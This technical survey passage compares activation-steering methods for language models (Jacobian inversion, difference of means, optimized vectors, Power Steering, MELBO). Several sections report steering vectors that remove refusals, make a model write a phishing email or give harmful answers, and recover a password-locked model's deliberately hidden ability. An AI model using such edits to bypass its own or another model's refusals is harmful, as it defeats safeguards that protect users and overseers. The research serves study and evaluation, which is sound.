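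The size of an edit is better judged against the natural variation between activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares edited activations in Gemma 3 with the originals, and natural activations from 3,000 trials with one another. The edited activations had a cosine above 0.99 with the originals and differed from them in length by at most 10%. For pairs of natural activations, the middle 90% of cosines lay between 0.997 and 1.000. The edits were therefore small, but a cosine just above 0.99 would be below that range. An activation can also have a normal length and angle but be unusual in a direction that affects a later layer.

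### A different route to the same output

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an edit produces the right output for the wrong reason. A small network assigns an activation to class A if any of three units is active, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural activations. The table shows the result of adding the difference between the class means to one of class B's natural activations.

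| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The edit changes the class only by activating unit 3, which is inactive for every natural example. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the model had computed class A in the usual way.

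Such a change can also affect the output in only some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that unit 3 also contributes to a third class, C. The edited activation still leads to class A in some contexts, but in others it leads to class C, which those contexts would not produce on their own.

They also measured three common kinds of intervention in real models, including adding differences of means. In each case, the edited activations as a group differed more from natural ones than natural ones did from each other. This doesn't show that the edits made the models compute their outputs in an abnormal way. A difference that has no effect on any later computation doesn't undermine conclusions about that computation as a whole.

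### Concepts that lie on curves

Natural activations may also lie on a curve, and a straight edit can move an activation off it. Suppose a model represents the seven weekdays as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday to the point for Thursday gives a point 1.76 from the centre, and the nearest day is still Thursday. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day stands out.

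Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues found such a circle in Llama 3.1 8B (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*). They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer at a late layer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then steered from one answer to another, either in a straight line or along the curve.

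The model's prediction passed through the days in order along the curve but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. The table shows how much the outputs differed from the model's natural outputs, summed over the whole path.

| Questions about | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

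Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while curved steering changed only 64 directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Part of the gap between the methods could come from this difference rather than from their paths. Both paths end at a natural average, so the results don't count against completely swapping one day for another. The problem arises at intermediate strengths, or when someone reuses a vector from a different starting point.

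*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of an intermediate target. The model's predictions followed a bell curve with a mean of 300, and the aim was to move the mean to 500. Moving the activations in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700 brought the mean to 500 but made the predictions too spread out. Following the curved path kept the spread close to its original value. An inversion that specified only the mean could also make the predictions too spread out, because it would not constrain the spread.

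For a short edit that starts along the curve, the distance from the curve grows with the square of the edit's length. In tests on artificial curved surfaces, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the advantage of curved steering grew with the curvature and the steering strength. However, the shortest edit need not start along the curve, because it lies in the directions that affect the chosen outputs, and these may point away from the natural activations.

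Wurgaft and colleagues also started from natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce them. The paths they found resembled the fitted curve. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the path, compared with 42% for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%.

This suggests that working back from outputs can recover natural activations, but the setup made this easier. The search could move only along the 32 directions in which natural activations varied most, and the comparison ignored directions in which the fitted curve barely extends. A pseudo-inverse over all 4,096 dimensions has no such restriction. The tasks were also unusually simple, since the concept was itself the next word. The researchers haven't tested whether traits such as sycophancy have a comparable shape.

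Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, tested one such trait, whether a model refuses requests. Kim trained an invertible neural network to convert activations into new coordinates, changed one coordinate, and converted the result back. This worked about as well as linear methods while editing a single position. When Kim trained a linear network the same way, the effect nearly disappeared in both models.

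The edit's total length in Llama 3 8B was 3.5, compared with at least 1,800 for the linear methods. But most of the difference comes from the number of edits. One linear method added a vector of length about 3.2 at each of 572 positions on average.

The success of a curved map doesn't prove that the model uses a curve. Grant and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a flexible enough map can make almost any explanation fit a network. But Kim's method failed in early layers and weakened in late ones, which suggests that it was not flexible enough to find an effective edit in every layer.

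### When any working edit will do

Someone who only wants to control the model can accept all these objections and still use the edit. If it produces the desired behaviour on the relevant prompts without serious side effects, it doesn't matter whether the same change would ever occur in the model naturally. For this purpose, unnatural activations are a measurable practical risk.

Making steered activations more like natural ones can improve the text a model generates. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from ordinary web text. To move a steered activation back towards natural ones, they add noise to it and use the diffusion model to remove the noise. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the language model repeat the same phrase over and over, while the corrected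 activation produced a coherent sentence. Across 500 steering directions in an 8-billion-parameter model, the correction made the text more fluent at the same concept strength.

Luo and colleagues didn't test edits with exact target logits. The correction changes the activation after the edit, so a computed edit would probably miss its target and need another round of inversion.

### Testing whether an edit is natural

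An interpretation needs evidence for the other premises. One test restricts the edit to directions in which natural activations vary. Let the columns of B be the strongest of these directions, as perpendicular unit vectors. The shortest edit within their span is

d = B(JB)⁺y

If this restricted edit can't reach the target, the unrestricted one must rely on directions that natural activations rarely use, which is evidence against it as an account of the model. If it can, the model could in principle make the change within its usual range. Reaching the target still doesn't identify a single edit, because four outputs leave 60 of the 64 directions free. The span also contains the centre of the weekday circle, so the restriction doesn't prevent an edit from landing there.

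A variant gives more weight to directions with more natural variation. If Σ is the covariance matrix of natural activations, using Σ⁻¹ as the cost matrix in the earlier formula gives

d = ΣJᵀ(JΣJᵀ)⁻¹y

For Gaussian activations and linear outputs, this is the average natural change that accompanies the output change y. In the example where the second and third numbers move together, it gives (0, 1, 2), provided the first number varies independently. It equals the shortest edit if natural activations vary equally in all directions. But if natural activations lie on a curved set, their average can be unnatural. In Grant and colleagues' network, the mean of the two class A activations activates none of the units, so it falls in class B.

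A donor allows a more direct comparison, as in the relation edits. If the computed edit and the donor's activation have the same effect on one answer, this shows only that they agree on that output. Comparing activations in later layers is more informative. If the edited run resembles several donors there, and every unit active in the edited run is also active in at least one donor, the later layers are probably processing the edit as they would the natural change. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because donors also differ from the original prompt in ways unrelated to the answer.

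Grant and colleagues used a similar comparison to improve interventions that exchange part of one activation with another. They added a penalty for distance from the average of natural activations that should contain the same information. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty made the edited activations more natural without reducing the intervention's accuracy. In an artificial classification task, interventions that stayed closer to natural activations worked better on new classes. Distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

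The third test checks outputs that were not used to compute the edit. Suppose one such output has gradient (0, 1, 1). The natural change (0, 1, 2) raises it by 3, while the shortest edit (0, 1, 0) raises it by only 1, so this output distinguishes the two edits, which the original targets could not do. For the spider question, one could compute an edit that changes the model's answer to 6 legs, then ask whether the animal has antennae. If the model now answers as it would for an ant, the edit has probably changed its representation of the animal. If only the number of legs changes, the edit may have affected only that answer, or the model may store the two facts separately.

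Each independent output added to the test removes one free direction, but no finite set of prompts can rule out a change that appears only in an untested context.

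## Comparison with difference-of-means and optimized vectors

The table compares inversion with the two usual ways to get a steering vector.

| | Difference of means | Optimized vector | Inverted Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | examples with and without the behaviour | at least one prompt with a wanted or unwanted output | at least one prompt with target values for chosen outputs |
| Backward passes | none | one per example at every step | one per output and example for each new Jacobian |
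| Main assumption | whatever differs between the two sets of activations also causes the behaviour | a low loss on the training examples carries over to new prompts | the Jacobian predicts the effect of each step |
| Usual result | one vector for many prompts | one vector for many prompts | a new edit for each prompt, or one edit for a batch |

The three methods need very different amounts of computation. With 40 four-choice questions, a difference of means takes 80 forward passes, one for each question in each of two conditions. Activation Flow takes 40 steps of 40 forward and 160 backward passes each, or 8,000 passes. Gradient descent takes 80,000 passes if it runs for 1,000 steps. These counts are for a single layer, so trying every layer multiplies them. All three methods still need little computation compared with training a model, and data is often harder to get than computing time.

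### What a difference of means measures

The standard method for constructing a steering vector is *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), a difference-of-means method that Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls the difference of means the most established method.

CAA usually starts from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. As *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes it, the experimenter appends "(A)" or "(B)" to each question, runs the model on both versions, and records the activation at the letter. The vector is the average difference over N questions:

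v = average of h(question with matching answer) − h(question with other answer)

If the matching answer were always A, v would also contain whatever distinguishes the letter A from the letter B. When the matching letter varies, this part cancels out.

The difference of means measures how activations differ between two conditions. Its formula doesn't involve the later layers, so the vector can include differences that have no effect on the output. Suppose the first number in a residual stream averages 5 in polite replies and 1 in curt ones, while the second averages 0.3 and 0.1. The difference of means is then (4, 0.2). If the logit of "please" has the gradient (0, 10), adding this vector raises the logit by 2, entirely because of the second number. The shortest edit with the same effect is (0, 0.2), which is about a twentieth as long.

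The vector can also have the opposite of the intended effect. If the gradient were (−1, 10), the first number would lower the logit by 4 and the second would raise it by 2, so adding the "polite" vector would make "please" less likely. In natural polite replies, information at other positions could outweigh the effect of the first number, but a steering vector doesn't supply that information.

Checking how well the vector separates the two sets of activations wouldn't reveal the problem. A common score, d′, compares the distance between the two sets along v with the spread within them. In this example, d′ could be very high because of the first number alone.

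### How reliable CAA is

Azizi and colleagues cite earlier work in which CAA vectors shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also finds that a CAA vector's effect varies from sample to sample and is unreliable for many behaviours.

A wrong sign explains only part of this. Azizi and colleagues' vector for strengthening refusal in Qwen2.5-7B weakened it instead, and after they reversed the vector at one layer, the refusal rate was still only 68%, compared with 78% without steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component along the most sensitive directions made up only 2.6% of the CAA vector's squared length, but removing it cut the divergence between steered and unsteered predictions to between a quarter and a third of its original value. The researchers used only 20 pairs of examples per behaviour,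 so some of the harmful component may be sampling noise that a larger dataset would reduce.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* subtracted a refusal direction from the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, which left the model's answers unchanged at the first layer but stopped it from refusing at layer 13. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs an example in which the best layer depends on the input, and steering at the other layer pushes the model away from the desired behaviour. *Sweep Less, Steer More* cites earlier tests which found that vectors made from multiple-choice questions can also transfer poorly to open-ended answers.

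Differences of means work well for some simple formatting instructions. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, subtracted activations on prompts without an instruction from activations on the same prompts with it. Adding the resulting vector to Gemma-2-9b-it's activations produced valid JSON in 97.6% of cases and all-lowercase text in 95.6%, even though the prompts asked for neither. Prompting for lowercase text worked only 80% of the time. Every JSON answer began with "fastjson", but adding that word to the prompt worked less well than adding the vector, so the vector affected more than the first word. On mathematical reasoning, vectors from a sparse autoencoder did better than differences of means.

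*AxBench*, a benchmark from 2025, compares steering methods on a broader task, in which the model has to follow an instruction while working a given concept, such as baseball, into its answer. GPT-4o gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets a zero on any of them, for example by ignoring the instruction, gets zero overall.

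Prompting beat every other method on this task, and fine-tuning came second. Differences of means were among the best methods for detecting a concept in the activations but did much worse at steering, as one would expect if they measure how activations differ and not the effects of changing them.

AxBench also ranked sparse autoencoders poorly, but this result depended on how the researchers chose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to match features to concepts and scored close to a LoRA adapter, though still below prompting. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas the original test used one strength for all features, so better labels may not explain the whole gain. A difference of means could also score higher with more tuning.

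### Vectors trained on one example or many

An optimized vector avoids the main weakness of CAA because its loss is computed from the model's output. If a direction doesn't affect the output, the gradient along it is zero, so training never moves the vector in that direction.

In *One-Shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-Relevant Behaviors in LLMs* (2025), Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan trained vectors on a single example. They pick a prompt x and a continuation y, and adjust the vector v by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. To promote the continuation, they minimize

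−log p(y | x, v)

which is the sum of the losses on its tokens. To suppress it, they minimize −log(1 − p(y | x, v)) instead. They can also combine the two, for example by making a refusal less likely and a helpful answer more likely.

Vectors trained this way to suppress refusals also worked on other requests, with an attack success rate of 96.9% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts. In another experiment, Dunefsky and Cohan trained vectors to make a model write insecure code, and the same vectors led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. One example was thus enough to produce a general change, but the loss didn't determine what that change would be.

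More training data doesn't guarantee that a vector transfers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used 48,000 examples to train a vector that made a model imitate a small random neural network. The vector worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed when the inputs were perturbed, while a fine-tuned model kept some of its accuracy. A fixed vector can still work well on tasks that the model can nearly do already. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning and recovered a large part of the reasoning improvement from full fine-tuning. The vector at the last layer mostly changed which token the model generated first.

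Optimized vectors often differ greatly from the difference of means for the same concept. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied models that had learned to treat a codename such as "City 12345" as London. The obvious steering vector, the average activation for "London" minus the activation for the codename, works well in early layers. Trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it and also differed considerably between training runs.

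### Gradient descent as a filter

In a linear model, gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early acts as a filtered inverse, and the filter follows from the update rule. With target change y and loss ½‖Jd − y‖², each step of size η replaces the edit d with

d + ηJᵀ(y − Jd)

Consider one pair of singular directions with singular value σ. Let c be the edit's coefficient along the input direction and b the target's component along the output direction. The step changes c to

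c + ησ(b − σc)

The pseudo-inverse would set c to b/σ. Subtracting b/σ from both sides shows that each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ησ². If c starts at zero, that distance is b/σ at first, so after n steps

c = [(1 − (1 − ησ²)ⁿ)/σ] · b

If ησ² is below 2 for the largest singular value, the power shrinks to zero for every nonzero σ, so d approaches J⁺y. The next table shows the number that multiplies b after 1,000 steps with η = 0.01, and the corresponding number for two other methods.

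| Singular value | Full inverse | Gradient descent, 1,000 steps | Tikhonov, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.98 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Gradient descent has fully fitted the direction with σ = 1, while the direction with σ = 0.01 gets a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 100. Early stopping is therefore a gradual form of truncation. The cut-off is near σ = 1/√(nη), about 0.32 here, and four times as many steps would halve it. For very small σ, the multiplier is close to nησ, the same as for Tikhonov regularization with λ = 1/(nη).

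The number of steps therefore has to be chosen, like the rank of a truncated inverse. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) uses a separate validation set to choose it when steering speech recognition models. It starts each vector at zero, trains for 500 steps, tests the vectors 15 times along the way, and keeps those with the fewest character errors. The stopping rule in the Activation Flow experiments was not tuned. Gradient descent may have done worse than the five-direction inverse with 40 questions partly because it ran for too long, since a long run approaches the exact solution, which overfitted.

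The optimized vector also depends on where gradient descent starts. Every gradient is a combination of the rows of J, so gradient descent never changes the part of d that lies in the null space. If d starts at zero, that part stays zero and the result is the shortest solution. With a random start, the null-space part of the starting vector remains in the result. If two runs reach the same J⁺y but keep unrelated null-space parts of the same length as J⁺y, the cosine between the two results is about 0.5, even though they have identical effects on the chosen outputs. This may be one reason training runs with different seeds give such different vectors.

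### Where the equivalence fails

In a real model, the Jacobian changes as the vector grows. Each step adds a combination of the current Jacobian's rows, so the final vector may lie outside the row space of the first Jacobian and may not be the shortest edit. The filter formula also no longer holds. A direction that was weak at the start can become strong once the activation leaves its basin, and gradient descent then fits it quickly. The order in which directions are learned therefore depends on the path as well as the initial singular values.

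To stay closer to the linear case, *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) starts its vector at zero and limits its length throughout training. A limit is also useful because most optimized vectors are trained with cross-entropy loss, which has no target value for the logits. Every increase in the wanted token's logit lead, such as from 5 to 10, lowers the loss at least slightly, so in a linear model the vector can keep growing indefinitely. With a squared error, training stops changing the vector once the logits reach their targets.

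The optimizer also affects the result. *Beyond Owls* trains with a version of Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. If the first gradient is (2, 0.5), plain gradient descent moves four times as far along the first coordinate as along the second, whereas Adam's first step moves equally far along both. Adam can therefore move the vector into the null space even when the vector starts at zero, and the result depends on the coordinates used for the residual stream.

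Unlike a single inverse, gradient descent measures the model's real output at every step and corrects the edit. Activation Flow also does this, in fewer steps that each take more compute. The effect of a single gradient without these corrections depends on the model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) steered models to prefer particular animals, had them write number sequences, and averaged the original model's gradients on those sequences. Using this average as a steering vector is roughly equivalent to training a vector from zero for one step. The vectors produced moderate but consistent shifts towards the right animal in Gemma-2b-it and smaller shifts in Llama-3.1-8B.

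### Power Steering and MELBO

Some methods use the Jacobian without inverting it or specifying a target. *MELBO*, introduced in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, looks for behaviours that nobody has named in advance. It adds a fixed-length vector at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Different random starts lead to different vectors, and the experimenter reads the text the model generates with each vector to find out what it does.

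A vector trained on a single arithmetic prompt made Qwen-1.8B-Base reason step by step, raising its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. But many of these vectors aren't useful. Of 32 vectors trained on a request that Qwen-14B-Chat refuses, most only reworded the refusal.

If the vector is short, the best choice is close to the leading singular direction v₁ of the Jacobian J from the early layer to the later one. *Power Steering* computes that direction and the next strongest ones directly. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result, and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along each singular direction by the square of its singular value. With singular values of 10 and 5, the stronger component grows four times as much per round as the weaker one, so after five rounds the ratio between them has increased about a thousandfold. For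 one pair of layers, the calculation takes the equivalent of about 15 forward passes and gives several vectors.

*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand) compares Power Steering with CAA and MELBO on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's evaluations of traits associated with risks from advanced AI. The two measures are the difference between the logits of the two possible first tokens and another model's judgement of the generated answers.

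| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| steering within an evaluation | Power Steering and MELBO both stronger than CAA |
| transfer between evaluations | Power Steering and MELBO both better than CAA |
| difference in first-token logits | Power Steering close to MELBO |
| judged answers | MELBO modestly better than Power Steering |

The small gap on the logits suggests that the linear approximation captures most of what MELBO finds in this model. But a list of singular vectors doesn't show which one controls a given trait, or which sign to use, so the experimenter has to test them. In an earlier trial on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, *Power Steering* generated 12 vectors by each of the two methods and chose the best using logits on the evaluation prompts. This favours those methods over CAA, which had only one vector, computed from 150 prompts. The chosen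 Power Steering vector had one of the smallest singular values of its 12, so the size of the singular value was a poor guide to usefulness. However, CAA never stopped the model from giving a clear answer in that trial, while strong edits by the other methods did.

*Deep causal transcoding* also compares linear and nonlinear versions of a method, and its results favour the nonlinear one more clearly. It uses a small network to approximate how edits at one layer affect a later layer. The linear version takes the singular vectors of the Jacobian, and the exponential version is closely related to MELBO. When used to find vectors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests, the exponential version generalized better and the linear version gave the weakest results.

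*Deep causal transcoding* attributes this to a constraint on singular vectors, which must be perpendicular even though the model's features needn't be. Suppose one output responds to the direction (1, 0) and another to (0.6, 0.8). The leading singular vector points along the sum of these directions, (1.6, 0.8), and moves both outputs equally. The second singular vector points along their difference. Neither isolates a feature, but the pseudo-inverse can. Given a target that raises the first output by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, it returns the edit (1, −0.75). An inverse therefore avoids the problem if someone can specify the target, but these methods are meant to remove the need to specify one.

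The nonlinear version can also be fast. It found 512 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model in about 30 seconds on one H100. On a mathematics model that underperformed without a password, it raised accuracy from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden ability. This makes it a natural alternative to Activation Flow when an evaluator has no answer key.

### Strong directions that help and harm

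Power Steering's results are hard to reconcile with those of Azizi and colleagues, who found that the most sensitive directions disrupt steering. In Qwen3-8B, the leading singular vector from each of several layers made the model write a phishing email it had previously refused to write. Azizi and colleagues also tried to undo refusals, in Qwen2.5-7B. When they subtracted the sensitive part of a CAA vector, the model fully complied with only 2% of harmful requests, and 40% of its answers were partial and incoherent. Subtracting the rest of the vector prevented refusal in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for the whole vector.

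This may be because the two studies use the sensitive directions differently. Power Steering tries each direction separately and keeps those that work. Azizi and colleagues combine 15 directions in the proportions in which they occur in a difference of means, so a useful direction could have the wrong sign or be outweighed by the others. They also derive their directions from a loss averaged over 12 prompts and measure sensitivity at the output instead of at an intermediate layer.

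Refusal may also be an unusually easy behaviour to remove. *Deep causal transcoding* found evidence of more than 200 linearly independent directions that remove it. A method can therefore succeed on refusal without being good at finding a specific direction. The same caveat applies to the one-shot optimized vectors.

### Choosing a method

The AxBench results suggest trying a prompt first for ordinary control. If prompting isn't possible, a difference of means is a sensible starting point when examples of both behaviours are available, especially for format or style. It needs no gradients, and testing it on a small set of held-out prompts can reveal a poorly chosen layer or a wrong sign.

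Optimized vectors suit behaviours that are easier to demonstrate than to reduce to a few numbers. Someone can write the answer a model should give and train the vector on all of its tokens, whereas an inverse would need a target for each token. Optimized vectors are also a good choice with very few examples, if the experimenter tries several random starting points. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which trains its edits on 800 contrasting pairs, found that results varied more with the starting point on larger models.

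Inversion is most useful when the experimenter needs to control each of a short list of outputs separately. In direct comparisons, it beat averaged activations on relations, recovered hidden abilities on one lock where honest activations failed, and caused fewer side effects than a difference of means in *FishBack*. Singular vectors and MELBO are better for exploring what a model can do when there is no target.

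These recommendations are based on separate experiments with different models and amounts of tuning. No published test seems to compare all three families on the same behaviour, with the same examples and equal tuning of layers and strengths. Ayyub and Strand could add one by inverting the Jacobians they already compute, using the difference between two behaviours at the later layer as the target. That would show whether specifying a target works better than picking the best of 12 singular vectors.

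No one appears to have compared early-stopped gradient descent with a truncated inverse while choosing both cut-offs on held-out prompts. If the two performed equally well under those conditions, the filter would explain most of the difference between them, and the choice would depend on computing time. The conflict over sensitive directions needs a simpler experiment that tests each of the 15 directions separately, with both signs, in the models and layers where Azizi and colleagues found that combining the directions does harm.
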